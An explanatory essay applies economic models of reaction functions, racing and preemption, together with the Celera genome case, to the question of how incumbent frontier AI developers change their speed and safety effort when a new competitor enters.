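# How Existing AI Developers Respond When a New Frontier Competitor Enters

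## What it means for a rival to respond to entry

Frontier AI developers are organisations that build AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the group has grown over time, with Anthropic founded in 2021 and xAI in 2023. When another developer (the entrant) reaches the frontier, the developers already there (the incumbents) can accelerate, hold their pace or concede ground. Accelerating means putting more money, staff and computing power into capability. Conceding ground means easing off, either because the incumbents no longer expect to be first or because the entrant has made speed less urgent.

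People who study AI policy disagree about which of these to expect. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) identify one obstacle to his proposal: a company may expect its competitors to keep going at full speed while it eases off. They add that rivals who share an interest in avoiding a bad outcome sometimes restrain one another. A new entrant could therefore lead existing developers either to speed up or to show restraint.

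All three answers compare what incumbents do with what they would have done without the new entrant. Comparing their behavior with the previous year's would be misleading, because AI developers speed up anyway. The economist Gan (2026) assumes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that a developer's computing power doubles every six months. A developer that keeps using the same share for research then has four times as much research computing power after a year, with or without a new rival. A developer that holds its pace is therefore following its existing plan, which may already include rapid growth.

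### Reaction functions

In economics, a firm's reaction function gives its best choice for each choice its rival might make. *Game Theory and Industrial Organization* (Bagwell and Wolinsky, 2002) uses a standard example in which two firms sell the same product at no production cost. The price, p = 1 − q₁ − q₂, falls as the amounts they sell, q₁ and q₂, rise. Firm 1 earns (1 − q₁ − q₂)q₁, which is highest at q₁ = (1 − q₂)/2. Firm 1 therefore does best to sell 0.4 if firm 2 sells 0.2, and 0.2 if firm 2 sells 0.6.

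Despite its name, a reaction function can also apply when two firms choose at the same time, each guessing what the other will do. Where their reaction functions cross, each firm's choice is the best reply to the other's, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. Explaining responses that build up over several rounds requires additional theory.

The slope of a firm's reaction function determines whether it responds to a rival's more aggressive play by becoming more or less aggressive itself. *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1983), a working paper that became a journal article in 1985, introduced the terms economists still use for the two cases. Two firms' choices are strategic complements if more aggressive play by one raises the other's marginal profit, meaning the extra profit from playing a little more aggressively itself. They are strategic substitutes if it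 lowers the other's marginal profit.

In symbols, let s be an incumbent's speed, r its rival's speed, and U(s, r) the incumbent's payoff. The marginal gain from speed is ∂U/∂s. The sign of the cross-partial derivative, ∂²U/∂s∂r, shows how that gain changes as the rival goes faster:

- ∂²U/∂s∂r > 0: speeds are strategic complements, and the reaction function slopes up.
- ∂²U/∂s∂r < 0: speeds are strategic substitutes, and the reaction function slopes down.

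At the incumbent's best speed s, the marginal gain from going faster is zero, since otherwise a slightly higher or lower speed would be better. When r changes, s must adjust until the marginal gain is zero again, so the slope is ds/dr = −(∂²U/∂s∂r)/(∂²U/∂s²). The denominator is negative at a maximum, so the slope has the same sign as the cross-partial ∂²U/∂s∂r.

The made-up payoff U = (a + br)s − ½s² can show both cases. Its marginal gain from s is a + br − s, so the best speed is s = a + br, and the cross-partial is b. The best speed rises with r when a = 3 and b = ½, and falls with r when a = 9 and b = −½.

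| Rival's speed | Incumbent's best speed, upward line (3 + ½r) | Incumbent's best speed, downward line (9 − ½r) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 7 | 5 |

Two identical developers settle at a speed of 6 on either line, so an observer cannot tell which line they are on until one of them changes speed. Suppose the rival drops from 6 to 2 and stays there. On the upward line, the incumbent slows to 4, and the combined speed falls from 12 to 6. On the downward line, the incumbent speeds up to 8, which offsets half of the rival's slowdown, and the combined speed falls only to 10.

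An entrant will usually leave incumbents worse off, since it takes customers and hires staff they wanted, but their response depends on the marginal gain, not the total. Subtracting 10r from the payoff above makes every increase in the rival's speed hurt the incumbent badly, yet the incumbent's best speed stays the same in every row of the table. Bulow and colleagues similarly criticised earlier work on entry for looking at the total profits of potential entrants when the marginal profits of established firms were what mattered.

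In a second example from Bagwell and Wolinsky, the two firms choose prices, and firm 1's sales are 1 − p₁ + αp₂, with α between 0 and 1. With no costs, firm 1's best price is (1 + αp₂)/2, which rises with the rival's price, so when one firm cuts its price, the other does too. Prices are complements in this example, but Bulow and colleagues showed that competition in either prices or quantities can produce substitutes or complements, depending on the shape of demand.

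Bagwell and Wolinsky report two attitudes to models whose predictions flip with a detail of the set-up. Sceptics treat the models as parables and put no weight on those predictions. Others think the quantity model suits investment in technology and capacity, while the price model suits the pricing that comes afterwards. On the second view, incumbents would tend to give way to an entrant that invests heavily in research, and to match its prices. This is at most a hint about AI, because neither textbook model includes a prize for arriving first or a disaster that would strike every firm at once, and either feature can reverse the predicted response.

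Judd (1989) made a more practical objection in *Cournot Versus Bertrand*, which is that firms choose prices and output together, and the two-way classification is of limited help when some of their choices are complements and others substitutes. AI developers choose a speed, a level of safety effort and a price. There is no reason for these to be all complements or all substitutes, so one has to consider each choice separately.

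### The number effect and the conduct effect

A reaction function is defined for a fixed set of competitors, but entry adds a developer with its own speed. The number effect is the change in incumbents' speed caused by having one more competitor, measured by imagining an entrant that behaves just as the incumbents do. The conduct effect is the change caused by how fast or carefully the entrant actually acts.

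In Gan's model, two existing developers do more capability research when a third enters, even if the entrant is slow and careful. Each developer picks the share of its computing power that goes to this research. Arriving earlier improves its chance of a commercial prize, but research by any developer adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out the value of every developer. Two developers each put in 11%, while three identical developers each put in 50%. If one of the three instead keeps to 0.06%, the other two settle at 35%.

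The number effect raises the incumbents' research share by 39 points, from 11% to 50%, and the conduct effect lowers it by 15 points, to 35%. The incumbents end up with about three times the research share they had before their very cautious rival appeared. If a less careful developer would otherwise have taken the entrant's place, the right comparison is between 35% and 50%, and the entrant calmed the race. If nobody would have, the right comparison is with 11%, and the entrant intensified the race.

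These figures illustrate a distinction and are not estimates. The 50% is an input, because Gan tuned the model so that three developers would choose it. The 11% depends on another assumption, that the industry's risk is the average of the developers' individual risks. Under averaging, a third developer that does almost nothing still dilutes the risk the other two create, so each of them counts a third of its own hazard instead of half. This dilution causes almost all of the rise from 11% to 35%. Gan also works out the case in which each developer's hazard stays the same however many developers there are. The formula for that case gives two developers on their own nearly the same incentive to race as two developers beside an idle third, so an almost inactive entrant would change very little. Adding a fourth active developer to three can even lower each one's research share.

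*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds the same two opposing effects in a different model, in which firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do a wide range of cognitive work at or above human level. According to a summary by the University of Chicago Harris School (2026), where two of the three work, each firm in the model puts a larger share of its resources into speed as more firms enter. But if one firm can convincingly commit to moving cautiously, its competitors slow down too. If rivals do not believe the commitment, only the effect of the number of firms remains.

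### Speed and safety effort

Speed is how fast a developer advances capability. Safety effort is the resources and time it spends on lowering the chance that a system causes serious harm. A new entrant may lead a rival to change either, and both draw on the same resources. Engineers who test a model for dangerous behaviour have less time to train the next one, and a month of testing before release delays the release by a month. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first but leaves fewer resources for safety, while safety effort lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

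If a developer divides a fixed budget between only speed and safety, putting more into one means putting less into the other. For example, a developer with 100 units might put 60 into speed and 40 into safety. If it moves 10 units to speed because a rival has appeared, it accelerates and cuts its safety effort to 30. The amount it puts into safety can therefore be calculated from the amount it puts into speed.

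Real developers also use their chips to serve customers. Gan divides computing power among all three uses, and in the baseline, capability research takes 50%, safety research 5%, and customers 45%. An incumbent in that position could respond to an entrant by moving computing power from customers to capability research without cutting safety research, or even by increasing both kinds of research. When Gan imposes a 25% safety share on all three developers, they raise capability research to 75%, and customers get nothing. This happens partly because serving customers earns the developers no payoff in the model. A company that pays for its chips partly out of sales would be hurt well before its customers' share reached zero.

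The budget can also grow. If a rival's entry convinces investors that the field is worth more, incumbents may raise more money and spend more on everything at once. The effect on risk is then unclear. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above a critical level.

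### How a response shows up

Fudenberg and Koh treat speed as a number between zero (a pause) and one (a flat-out race). People outside a developer cannot observe this number directly, so they have to infer a response from research spending, the share of computing power that goes to research, release dates, the length of testing before release, or price.

Research spending is the broadest of these and the hardest to interpret, because it usually covers safety work as well as capability work. It also rises when investors are generous, regardless of who has just entered the market.

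The share of computing power that goes to research is closer to what the models mean by speed, but developers seldom publish it. A large change in the share can also mean a small change in speed. In Gan's calibration, a developer that halves its research share from 50% to 25% takes 22.1 months instead of 18 to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The difference is small partly because quadrupling research computing power only doubles the pace of progress, and partly because the slower developer has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage.

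Release dates are public and precise, which makes them a natural measure to compare with the date of a rival's arrival, but they lag behind developers' actual capabilities. Developers have in-house systems that the public has not seen, which Fudenberg and Koh model by making each firm's capability visible only after a fixed delay. An incumbent could therefore have accelerated months before any release showed it. Release dates also reflect both research speed and safety effort, since a developer can launch earlier by cutting tests short without speeding up its research.

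An early release can result from faster research or shorter testing, so it helps to consider the length of testing alongside the release date. If the launch came early and testing took as long as usual, the research probably went faster. If the developer shortened testing by as much as it moved up the launch, it probably cut safety effort, and its research may not have sped up at all. However, better tools or more testers can also shorten testing without weakening it.

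Price cuts are the easiest response to observe but the least informative about progress at the frontier. An incumbent that cuts prices to avoid losing customers to an entrant will probably serve more customers, and the chips used to serve them are unavailable for research. A price war could therefore slow capability work for a time, even though it looks like fiercer competition from outside.

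## The view that incumbents speed up

Many people expect a new rival to make existing developers go faster, since each wants to be first and none wants to lose business. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a developer that risks losing market share to less cautious competitors if it delays a release for more testing. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that an advantage from moving first can lead firms to release AI systems too early, even when the same firms would have chosen the best date for society if they had acted together to maximise their joint profit. But they also describe firms that delay release to learn from their rivals' experiments.

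### Critics of safety-motivated developers

Some of the strongest statements of this view concern companies whose founders said they wanted to make AI safer. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, Google's DeepMind was already trying to build AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and helped define the problem of aligning AI with human aims, has written that the launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival". According to Markowitz, in *Will AI save us or destroy us?*, Yudkowsky "realized that humanity probably wasn't going to survive" on the day of the launch. He complained that people worried about AI had begun to cooperate, and that OpenAI turned their attention to who would build AGI first.

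Other critics also say that the former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic sped up AI development while claiming to make it safer. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced that he was resigning from Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported his view that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors to the most advanced model than about safety.

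Coxon has seen both companies from the inside, which gives his account some weight, but he was describing how they compete now, not claiming that OpenAI would have gone more slowly if Anthropic had never existed. The charge against OpenAI leaves a similar question open. In *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter doubts that OpenAI's launch did much net damage to cooperation, because that depends on what would have happened otherwise. DeepMind might have gone just as fast, or another company might have taken OpenAI's place.

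*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Supporters of racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, but the paper rejects that description. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer would race as hard against a slow rival as against a fast one. Yudkowsky's charge also requires that racing by one developer makes others more likely to race, since he thinks one organisation's behaviour changed what the others did.

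### A race in which teams cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early formal version of the argument. In its model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so taking more precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

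A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The number e, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, and a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all of them choose the same safety level s. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain from the cut is εse/μ. But the cut also makes the team's own AI more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. Since a team wins with probability 1/n, this lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = μ/(en), or full safety if that figure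 is above 1.

In this calculation, cutting safety helps a team just as much against four rivals as against one. But with four rivals, the team is less likely to be the one that builds the AI, so it expects less harm from its own carelessness. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, three choose 1/3 and five choose 1/5. The probability of disaster rises from 50% with two teams to 67% with three and 80% with five.

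If the teams can see one another's capabilities, the size of the leader's lead limits how much safety it can choose and still win. To win, the runner-up would have to set its safety level below the leader's by at least Δ, the gap in their capabilities. Once the leader has lowered its safety to Δ/e, this is no longer worthwhile for the runner-up, so the leader goes no lower. Adding teams tends to narrow the gap between the top two. With the same values of μ and e, the probability of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five.

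More teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then cut safety, while strong ones have less need to, so a disaster happens only if a weak team wins, which is unlikely when there are many teams. With e = ½, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 19% to 44% when μ = 2, but lowers it from 3.0% to 1.3% when μ = 5. A high μ means that capability matters much more than cutting safety, and the risk is then small even with two teams.

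Each team's capability is fixed in this model, so a team can't hire more researchers or buy more chips and can go faster only by taking fewer precautions. The model therefore supports the claim that an extra rival makes incumbents less careful, but gives no reason to expect them to spend more on research. Each team also chooses only once, though Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the same point through a series of small cuts to precautions, each made in response to the other teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses a similar model, likewise describes how a firm that cuts its safety to improve its chances encourages its competitors to do the same.

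### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms choose how much to spend on speed. The industry's total resources are fixed, so a new firm brings no money or chips of its own. The main result is that fragmentation, the division of those resources among more firms, shifts spending from safety to speed, which raises both the industry's total speed and the risk of catastrophe.

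Individual incumbents can slow down even as the industry as a whole speeds up. Take a made-up industry with 100 units of resources. If two firms have 50 units each and put 40% into speed, they spend 20 each, or 40 in total. If four firms have 25 units each and put 60% into speed, they spend 15 each, or 60 in total. The two original firms now give speed a higher priority but move more slowly. An entrant that mainly hires an incumbent's staff could have this effect. One that raises new money and buys new chips would be more likely to leave incumbents' resources intact.

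Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical number of firms, below which firms expect to gain from reaching AGI and above which they expect to lose but race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists, explained to the Harris School of Public Policy that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race. A firm therefore may as well try to win. On this account, entry could push an industry past the critical number without causing any firm to leave.

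### The hurdle for a month of delay

Gan asks how much safer one more month of delay would have to make AI for a developer to accept the delay. Let x be the share of computing power that a developer puts into capability research, with safety research fixed at 5%. Gan calls the time from automated machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists the takeoff period. A higher x makes this period end earlier, at date T(x). In the baseline, a higher x also raises the cumulative hazard H(x), the danger that builds up during takeoff, because safety knowledge has less time to accumulate.

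With N developers, each one's payoff is the product of three factors:

- e^(−average H), the probability that no developer causes a catastrophe, where the average is over all N developers;
- e^(−rT), the discount for arriving later, at a monthly rate r;
- Πp + B, the developer's expected reward, where B is the value it keeps in any case, Π is a commercial prize and p is its chance of winning the prize.

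Each month by which a developer arrives before a rival multiplies its odds of beating that rival by e^κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a one-year head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A developer that arrived a year before two rivals would win 55% of the time if those rivals arrived at the same time as each other, compared with 33% if all three arrived at once.

Suppose one of N identical developers puts slightly more computing power into research. Let H′ be the extra hazard per unit of research share and τ the number of months saved. The developer's own hazard rises by H′, but the average hazard rises by only H′/N, so the developer counts only H′/N. Each month saved is worth r because the payoff arrives sooner.

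A head start also improves the developer's chance of winning the prize. Among N equal developers this chance is 1/N, and it rises at a rate of κ(1/N)(1 − 1/N) per month of head start. Multiplying this rate by Π and dividing by the expected reward, Π/N + B, gives a proportional gain of κπ(N − 1)/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of the industry's total expected reward.

The developer stops adding research when the cost equals the gain:

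H′/N = τ[r + κπ(N − 1)/N]

Multiplying both sides by N/τ gives

H′/τ = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The left side is the hazard that one more month of delay would remove. The right side, the hurdle, is the smallest reduction in hazard that would persuade the developer to accept that delay.

The first term, Nr, reflects both impatience and the fact that each developer counts only one Nth of the hazard it adds. Under a common rule, developers would count the whole hazard and their hurdle would be r. Acting separately, they face a hurdle N times as high, even with no prize to win. The second term is the prize that a developer hopes to take from its N − 1 rivals. A common rule would also remove this term, because someone would win the prize at any speed.

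Gan's illustrative values are r = 0.25% a month and Π = 3B. The hurdles are in percentage points of cumulative hazard, so a hurdle of 5.0 means a month's delay must lower the cumulative hazard by 0.05.

| Developers | Nr | κ(N − 1)π | Hurdle (% a month) | Share of computing power for research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% |

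The 95% share is the maximum, because safety research takes the other 5%. With two developers, the takeoff period lasts 27.7 months and the probability of catastrophe is 53%. With three, the figures are 18 months and 75%, and with four, they are 14.6 months and 81%.

A third developer raises the hurdle by about 3.3 points, and 3.0 of those come from the second term, the contest for the prize. If a head start were half as valuable, three developers would put 8% of their computing power into research instead of 50%. If it were worth nothing, they would put in 0.33%. In this model, then, how strongly incumbents react to entry depends mostly on how much of the market the first to arrive would keep. If customers switch easily to whichever AI model is currently best, an early lead is worth less, and developers have less reason to hurry.

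Gan raises an important objection to his own result, which depends on averaging the developers' hazards. He uses the average to isolate the strategic effect of the number of developers, but it means that adding an identical developer does not make the industry more dangerous. If any one developer's system could cause a disaster by itself, it seems more natural to keep each developer's hazard fixed and let the total grow with each arrival.

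In that version, a developer counts the same part of its own hazard however many rivals it has. With three developers as the reference case, the hurdle becomes 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π. Using Gan's inputs, the hurdle is about 7.5% a month with two developers, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. A third developer still makes the others race harder, but it raises their hurdle by less than one percentage point, and a fourth or fifth lowers it.

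The contest term stops growing because each new rival also reduces everyone's chance of winning. With many rivals, more of what a developer expects to earn comes from B, the value it would keep without winning, so it has relatively less to gain from hurrying. In the cases Gan calculates, with one to five developers, total risk still rises with each added developer because more developers are creating hazard. An entrant could therefore increase total risk even as the incumbents slowed down.

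### Losing the value of waiting

In Gan's model, developers choose a pace for the whole takeoff period. Another argument concerns the moment of release, when a developer must decide whether to deploy a system now or keep working on its safety. A developer without rivals can wait, but if a rival is about to deploy, waiting may only let the rival go first. Economists call moving early for this reason preemption.

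Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, analyses this choice with two players. AGI is worth V to the leader, the player who deploys first, and deploying costs I. The system is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research (this π is unrelated to Gan's). If it is unsafe, a catastrophe costs each player D. The other player, the follower, gets a share S of the value, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The payoffs are:

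- leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is above the preemption threshold, I/((1 − 2S)π). But deployment has a positive expected payoff only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which rises with D. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region" because players in it deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

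Suppose that π = 0.8, S = 0, I = 10 and D = 400, figures chosen only for illustration. The preemption threshold is 12.5, and deployment is worth more than nothing only when V is above 112.5. If V is 50, the leader's payoff is 40 − 80 − 10 = −50 and the follower's is −80, so each player would rather lead. Doubling D to 800 makes the payoffs −130 and −160. Leading is still better by 30, and the upper threshold rises to 212.5. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the suicide region and deters nobody. (Tan's formal statement of this result subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order, but his algebra supports it.)

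The pressure is stronger for a developer that believes it is safer than its rival. If a player thinks its own system would be safe with probability π₁ and its rival's with a lower probability π₂, leading brings an extra benefit of D(π₁ − π₂), which Tan calls the saviour premium. In the example with D = 400, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 give a premium of 40. That exceeds the deployment cost of 10, so the player would deploy first even if AGI had no economic value. Tan attributes this kind of reasoning to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI. If he is right, the incumbents that care most about safety could react most strongly to an entrant they consider reckless.

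Tan's conclusion depends on his assumption that if one player waits, the rival deploys straight away, with the same chance of catastrophe. If waiting meant that neither player deployed, a player would compare deploying with a payoff of zero, and a large D would deter it. Tan defends the assumption by saying that the race is already under way and each player treats the other's acceleration as given. He contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which two players choose whether to race in the first place. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first.

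Fudenberg and Koh also find that the risk of a shared disaster can restrain competitors. In their model, two firms adjust their speeds continuously while society's ability to handle AI safely improves at a steady rate. When the firms are level, both pause if their capabilities are not too far above what is safe, and both race if they are further above it. According to Gan's summary, perpetual racing is possible when the risk of disaster is low but not when it is high. These firms can respond to each other over time, which Tan's players cannot do in their final decision. Tan's argument therefore seems strongest when a rival is very close to deploying something decisive, and weaker when an entrant is years away from that.

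Even if one accepts Tan's model in full, it describes only what happens when a developer with no competitors gains its first rival. That rival removes the value of waiting, so a later one would have little further effect on it. The AI industry already had several frontier developers by 2026.

### Celera and the Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded international effort to read the full sequence of human DNA, began in 1990 and was due to finish in 2005. It had no rival attempting the whole genome until May 1998, when the biologist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company, soon named Celera. The company planned to sequence the genome within three years and make money from the data.

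The public side reacted quickly. Within days the Wellcome Trust, the charity funding Britain's share of the work, doubled its funding for the Sanger Centre, its sequencing laboratory near Cambridge. That autumn the project's American leaders set a new timetable, with a rough "working draft" due by the end of 2001 and the finished sequence by the end of 2003. In March 1999 they moved the draft deadline up again, to spring 2000. The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000, and the public project completed its sequence in April 2003.

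Some of this acceleration would probably have happened without Celera, and the project might well have beaten its 2005 target. In late 1994 John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who led two of the largest public sequencing centres, proposed producing a less polished sequence by 2001, but the project's American leaders chose to run pilot studies instead. Sequencing technology was also improving. Perkin-Elmer's new automated machines went to the public centres as well as to Celera, and they would have made the work faster with or without a competitor.

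Celera's influence is easier to see in the timing of the decisions and in the choice to produce a draft first. The American leaders had passed over a similar plan in the mid-1990s but adopted one within months of Venter's announcement. Better machines help explain why a faster schedule was possible, but not why the Wellcome Trust acted within days. The second change also moved the public draft to a date before Celera's three-year deadline.

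The public project's leaders sped up less to compete for profit than to make the sequence freely available before a company could patent parts of it or charge for access. Its funders could also pay for a faster schedule, whereas an AI developer short of money might have to take staff from safety work. Haste did the project little harm because its scientists could fix the draft's gaps and errors over the next three years. A developer that released a dangerous AI system too early might not get the chance to correct it.

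## The view that incumbents hold their pace or give way

An AI developer might carry on as before when a new rival arrives, unlike the public genome project, which changed its plans soon after Celera appeared. The developer may already be racing for other reasons, have no spare computing power, have an existing product to protect, or consider the newcomer too small to matter.

### The race was on anyway

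People who start an AI company because they worry about AI have to explain why their arrival won't make the danger worse. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes rapid progress as a predictable result of the growth in computing power used for training. It bases this on scaling laws, which describe how an AI system's performance improves as it gets larger and trains on more data. Anthropic expected the computing power behind the largest models to grow about a thousandfold over the next five years. It said that it might prefer slower progress but had to prepare for the outcomes it expected. kouteiheika, a commenter on Hacker News, quotes a later text in which Anthropic calls its strategy a bet. The company reasons that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier.

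Taken strictly, the claim that the race would go on regardless means that developers' reaction functions are flat, so each would choose the same speed whatever speed its rivals chose. In the illustrative payoff U = (a + br)s − ½s², where s is the incumbent's speed and r is its rival's, this is the case b = 0, and the incumbent's best speed is always a. The claim also requires the number effect to be zero, meaning that adding a competitor doesn't change the incumbent's speed. Both conditions could hold if racing is each developer's best choice whatever the others do, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

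A founder may instead mean that another company would have filled the same place. This argument is compatible with incumbents reacting strongly to competition, because they would have faced the same number of competitors either way. But it requires that some other group had the skills and money to reach the frontier at about the same time.

The weak point in Anthropic's case is the step from scaling laws to inevitability. Scaling laws connect computing power to performance, but they don't explain why companies keep buying more of it. Anthropic's own history suggests that a few people can affect those purchases. In 2019 several of its future founders made the scaling laws precise, and the company says these results partly justified training GPT-3, a language model much larger than its predecessor. Progress might well have continued without any particular company, but at a different rate.

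Andy Matuschak complains in his notes on Anthropic's 2023 statement that the company does not discuss how its actions will affect other developers. Anthropic does warn that rapid progress may set off competitive races, and it says that safety-motivated research must not speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. But it never explains how its rivals would respond to its presence, so the complaint seems largely fair.

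Anthropic also acted as if the timing of releases mattered. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude once the best publicly available systems had narrowed the gap. If Anthropic had been sure that its rivals would not change their pace in response to a release, it would have had less reason to wait. Its own release date also depended on its rivals, because their progress narrowed the gap.

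### Limits on computing power

A reaction function is also flat where a developer can't go any faster. Suppose an incumbent's best speed is 3 + ½r, where r is its rival's speed, but its chips limit it to a speed of 5. It goes at 5 whether the rival's speed is 4, 6 or 8, but if the rival slows to 2, the incumbent slows to 4. A developer at its limit can therefore react to a slow entrant even if it doesn't react to a fast one.

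Developers can usually raise money faster than they can add chips, the memory those chips need and the electricity to run them. A developer that wants to respond to a new rival within a few months therefore has to rely mostly on machines it already owns or has ordered. If manufacturers have sold all their output, an entrant's purchases may even leave incumbents with fewer chips than they would otherwise have had, which would slow them down even if they wanted to speed up.

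How close developers are to this limit changes over time. In 2023 Anthropic noted that training a leading AI system still cost far less than building the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider, and concluded that there was much more room for growth. If entry leads incumbents to order more chips, they may also not speed up until the chips arrive, perhaps a year or more later.

Incumbents can speed up their research even when their total computing power is fixed. In Gan's model, when a new rival enters, they do so by shifting computing power from customers to research.

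Developers that already use most of their computing power for research have less room to increase that share. In Gan's model, raising the share for capability research from 50% to the maximum shortens the takeoff period by only 19%. The limit on chips thus weakens the response most among developers that were already racing hard.

Incumbents can also have their staff work longer hours. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites a report that Google co-founder Sergey Brin pushed the company's AI team to work 60-hour weeks, which he described as necessary to win the race to AGI. Longer hours need no extra chips, but they help less if researchers are already waiting for computing power to run experiments.

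Release dates are easier to change than the pace of research. Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back shows that a company can delay the launch of a finished model by months without buying any chips. A company worried about a new rival could instead release a finished model early.

A developer with no spare chips could also launch sooner by shortening testing. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, in which two countries race to AGI, each country can always go faster by moving resources away from reducing risk, and such a developer has the same option. Suppose it spends six months training each model and three months testing it, and starts training the next model as soon as testing begins. If it cuts testing to one month, every launch comes two months earlier, but a new model still appears every six months. The company gains two months once and tests less thoroughly from then on.

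A shortage of computing power is a good reason to expect incumbents' research to hold steady for a while, but it gives little reason to think they won't react to an entrant. It may even make them more likely to cut safety tests, because that is one of the few quick responses left to a developer without the spare chips to do more research.

### Replacing one's own product

When an incumbent releases a better product, it loses sales of its old one. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006), a survey of research on competition and innovation, defines the incentive to innovate as the difference between the profit a firm earns if it invests in research and the profit it earns if it doesn't. Suppose a monopolist earns 60 from its old product and would earn 100 from a new one. Inventing the new product is worth 40 to the monopolist, but 100 to a newcomer with no existing product. Kenneth Arrow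 made this argument in 1962, and economists now call it the replacement effect.

Arrow's monopolist has no competitor trying to invent the same thing. In 1982 Gilbert and David Newbery added a competitor. In their model, an incumbent and a newcomer compete for a patent on a new technology, and whoever spends more is certain to win. Suppose the incumbent earns 100 if it wins. If the newcomer wins, the newcomer earns 50 and the incumbent earns 20 from the old product. The newcomer would then spend up to 50 to win, while the incumbent would spend up to 80, the difference between 100 and 20.

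The incumbent's present profit of 60 does not affect this choice, because the incumbent loses it whoever wins. The incumbent outspends the newcomer whenever a monopoly earns more than two competing firms earn together, here 100 against 70. This is usually true because competition lowers prices. The exception is a drastic innovation, one so much better that the old product no longer limits its price. If the newcomer won, it would earn the full 100 and the incumbent nothing, so both would spend up to the same amount.

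Reinganum (1983), in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, changed one assumption, so that spending more makes discovery more likely but never certain. The incumbent keeps earning from its old product until someone succeeds, so speeding up discovery ends those profits sooner. Reinganum concluded that for drastic innovations, the incumbent invests less than the challenger. In her 1984 reply to Gilbert and Newbery, she added that the incumbent would therefore make the discovery less than half the time, so lasting monopolies are less of a concern.

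Her result compares the incumbent with the challenger, whereas the question here is how the incumbent changes when the challenger appears. Suppose the old product earns 6 a year and the incumbent discounts future profits at 10% a year. The product is worth 60 if nobody ever replaces it. A rival that might replace it at any time makes it worth less, because its profits may soon stop. With a yearly success rate h for the rival, the old product is worth 6/(0.1 + h). The new product is worth 100 to whoever invents it. Leaving out the incumbent's own research, to keep the arithmetic simple, gives:

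| Rival's success rate a year | Value of the old product | Incumbent's gain from inventing the new one |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 60 | 40 |
| 10% | 30 | 70 |
| 20% | 20 | 80 |
| 40% | 12 | 88 |

The incumbent always gains less than the 100 a newcomer would gain, in line with Reinganum's conclusion. But the incumbent's gain grows as the rival becomes more likely to succeed, so a rival's arrival gives it a reason to speed up. Gilbert likewise argues that an incumbent has little incentive to invest when a competitor is unlikely to innovate, but as much incentive as the competitor when the competitor is likely to succeed and the innovation is drastic. The replacement effect therefore explains why a monopolist might be slow before anyone enters, but not why it would stay slow afterwards.

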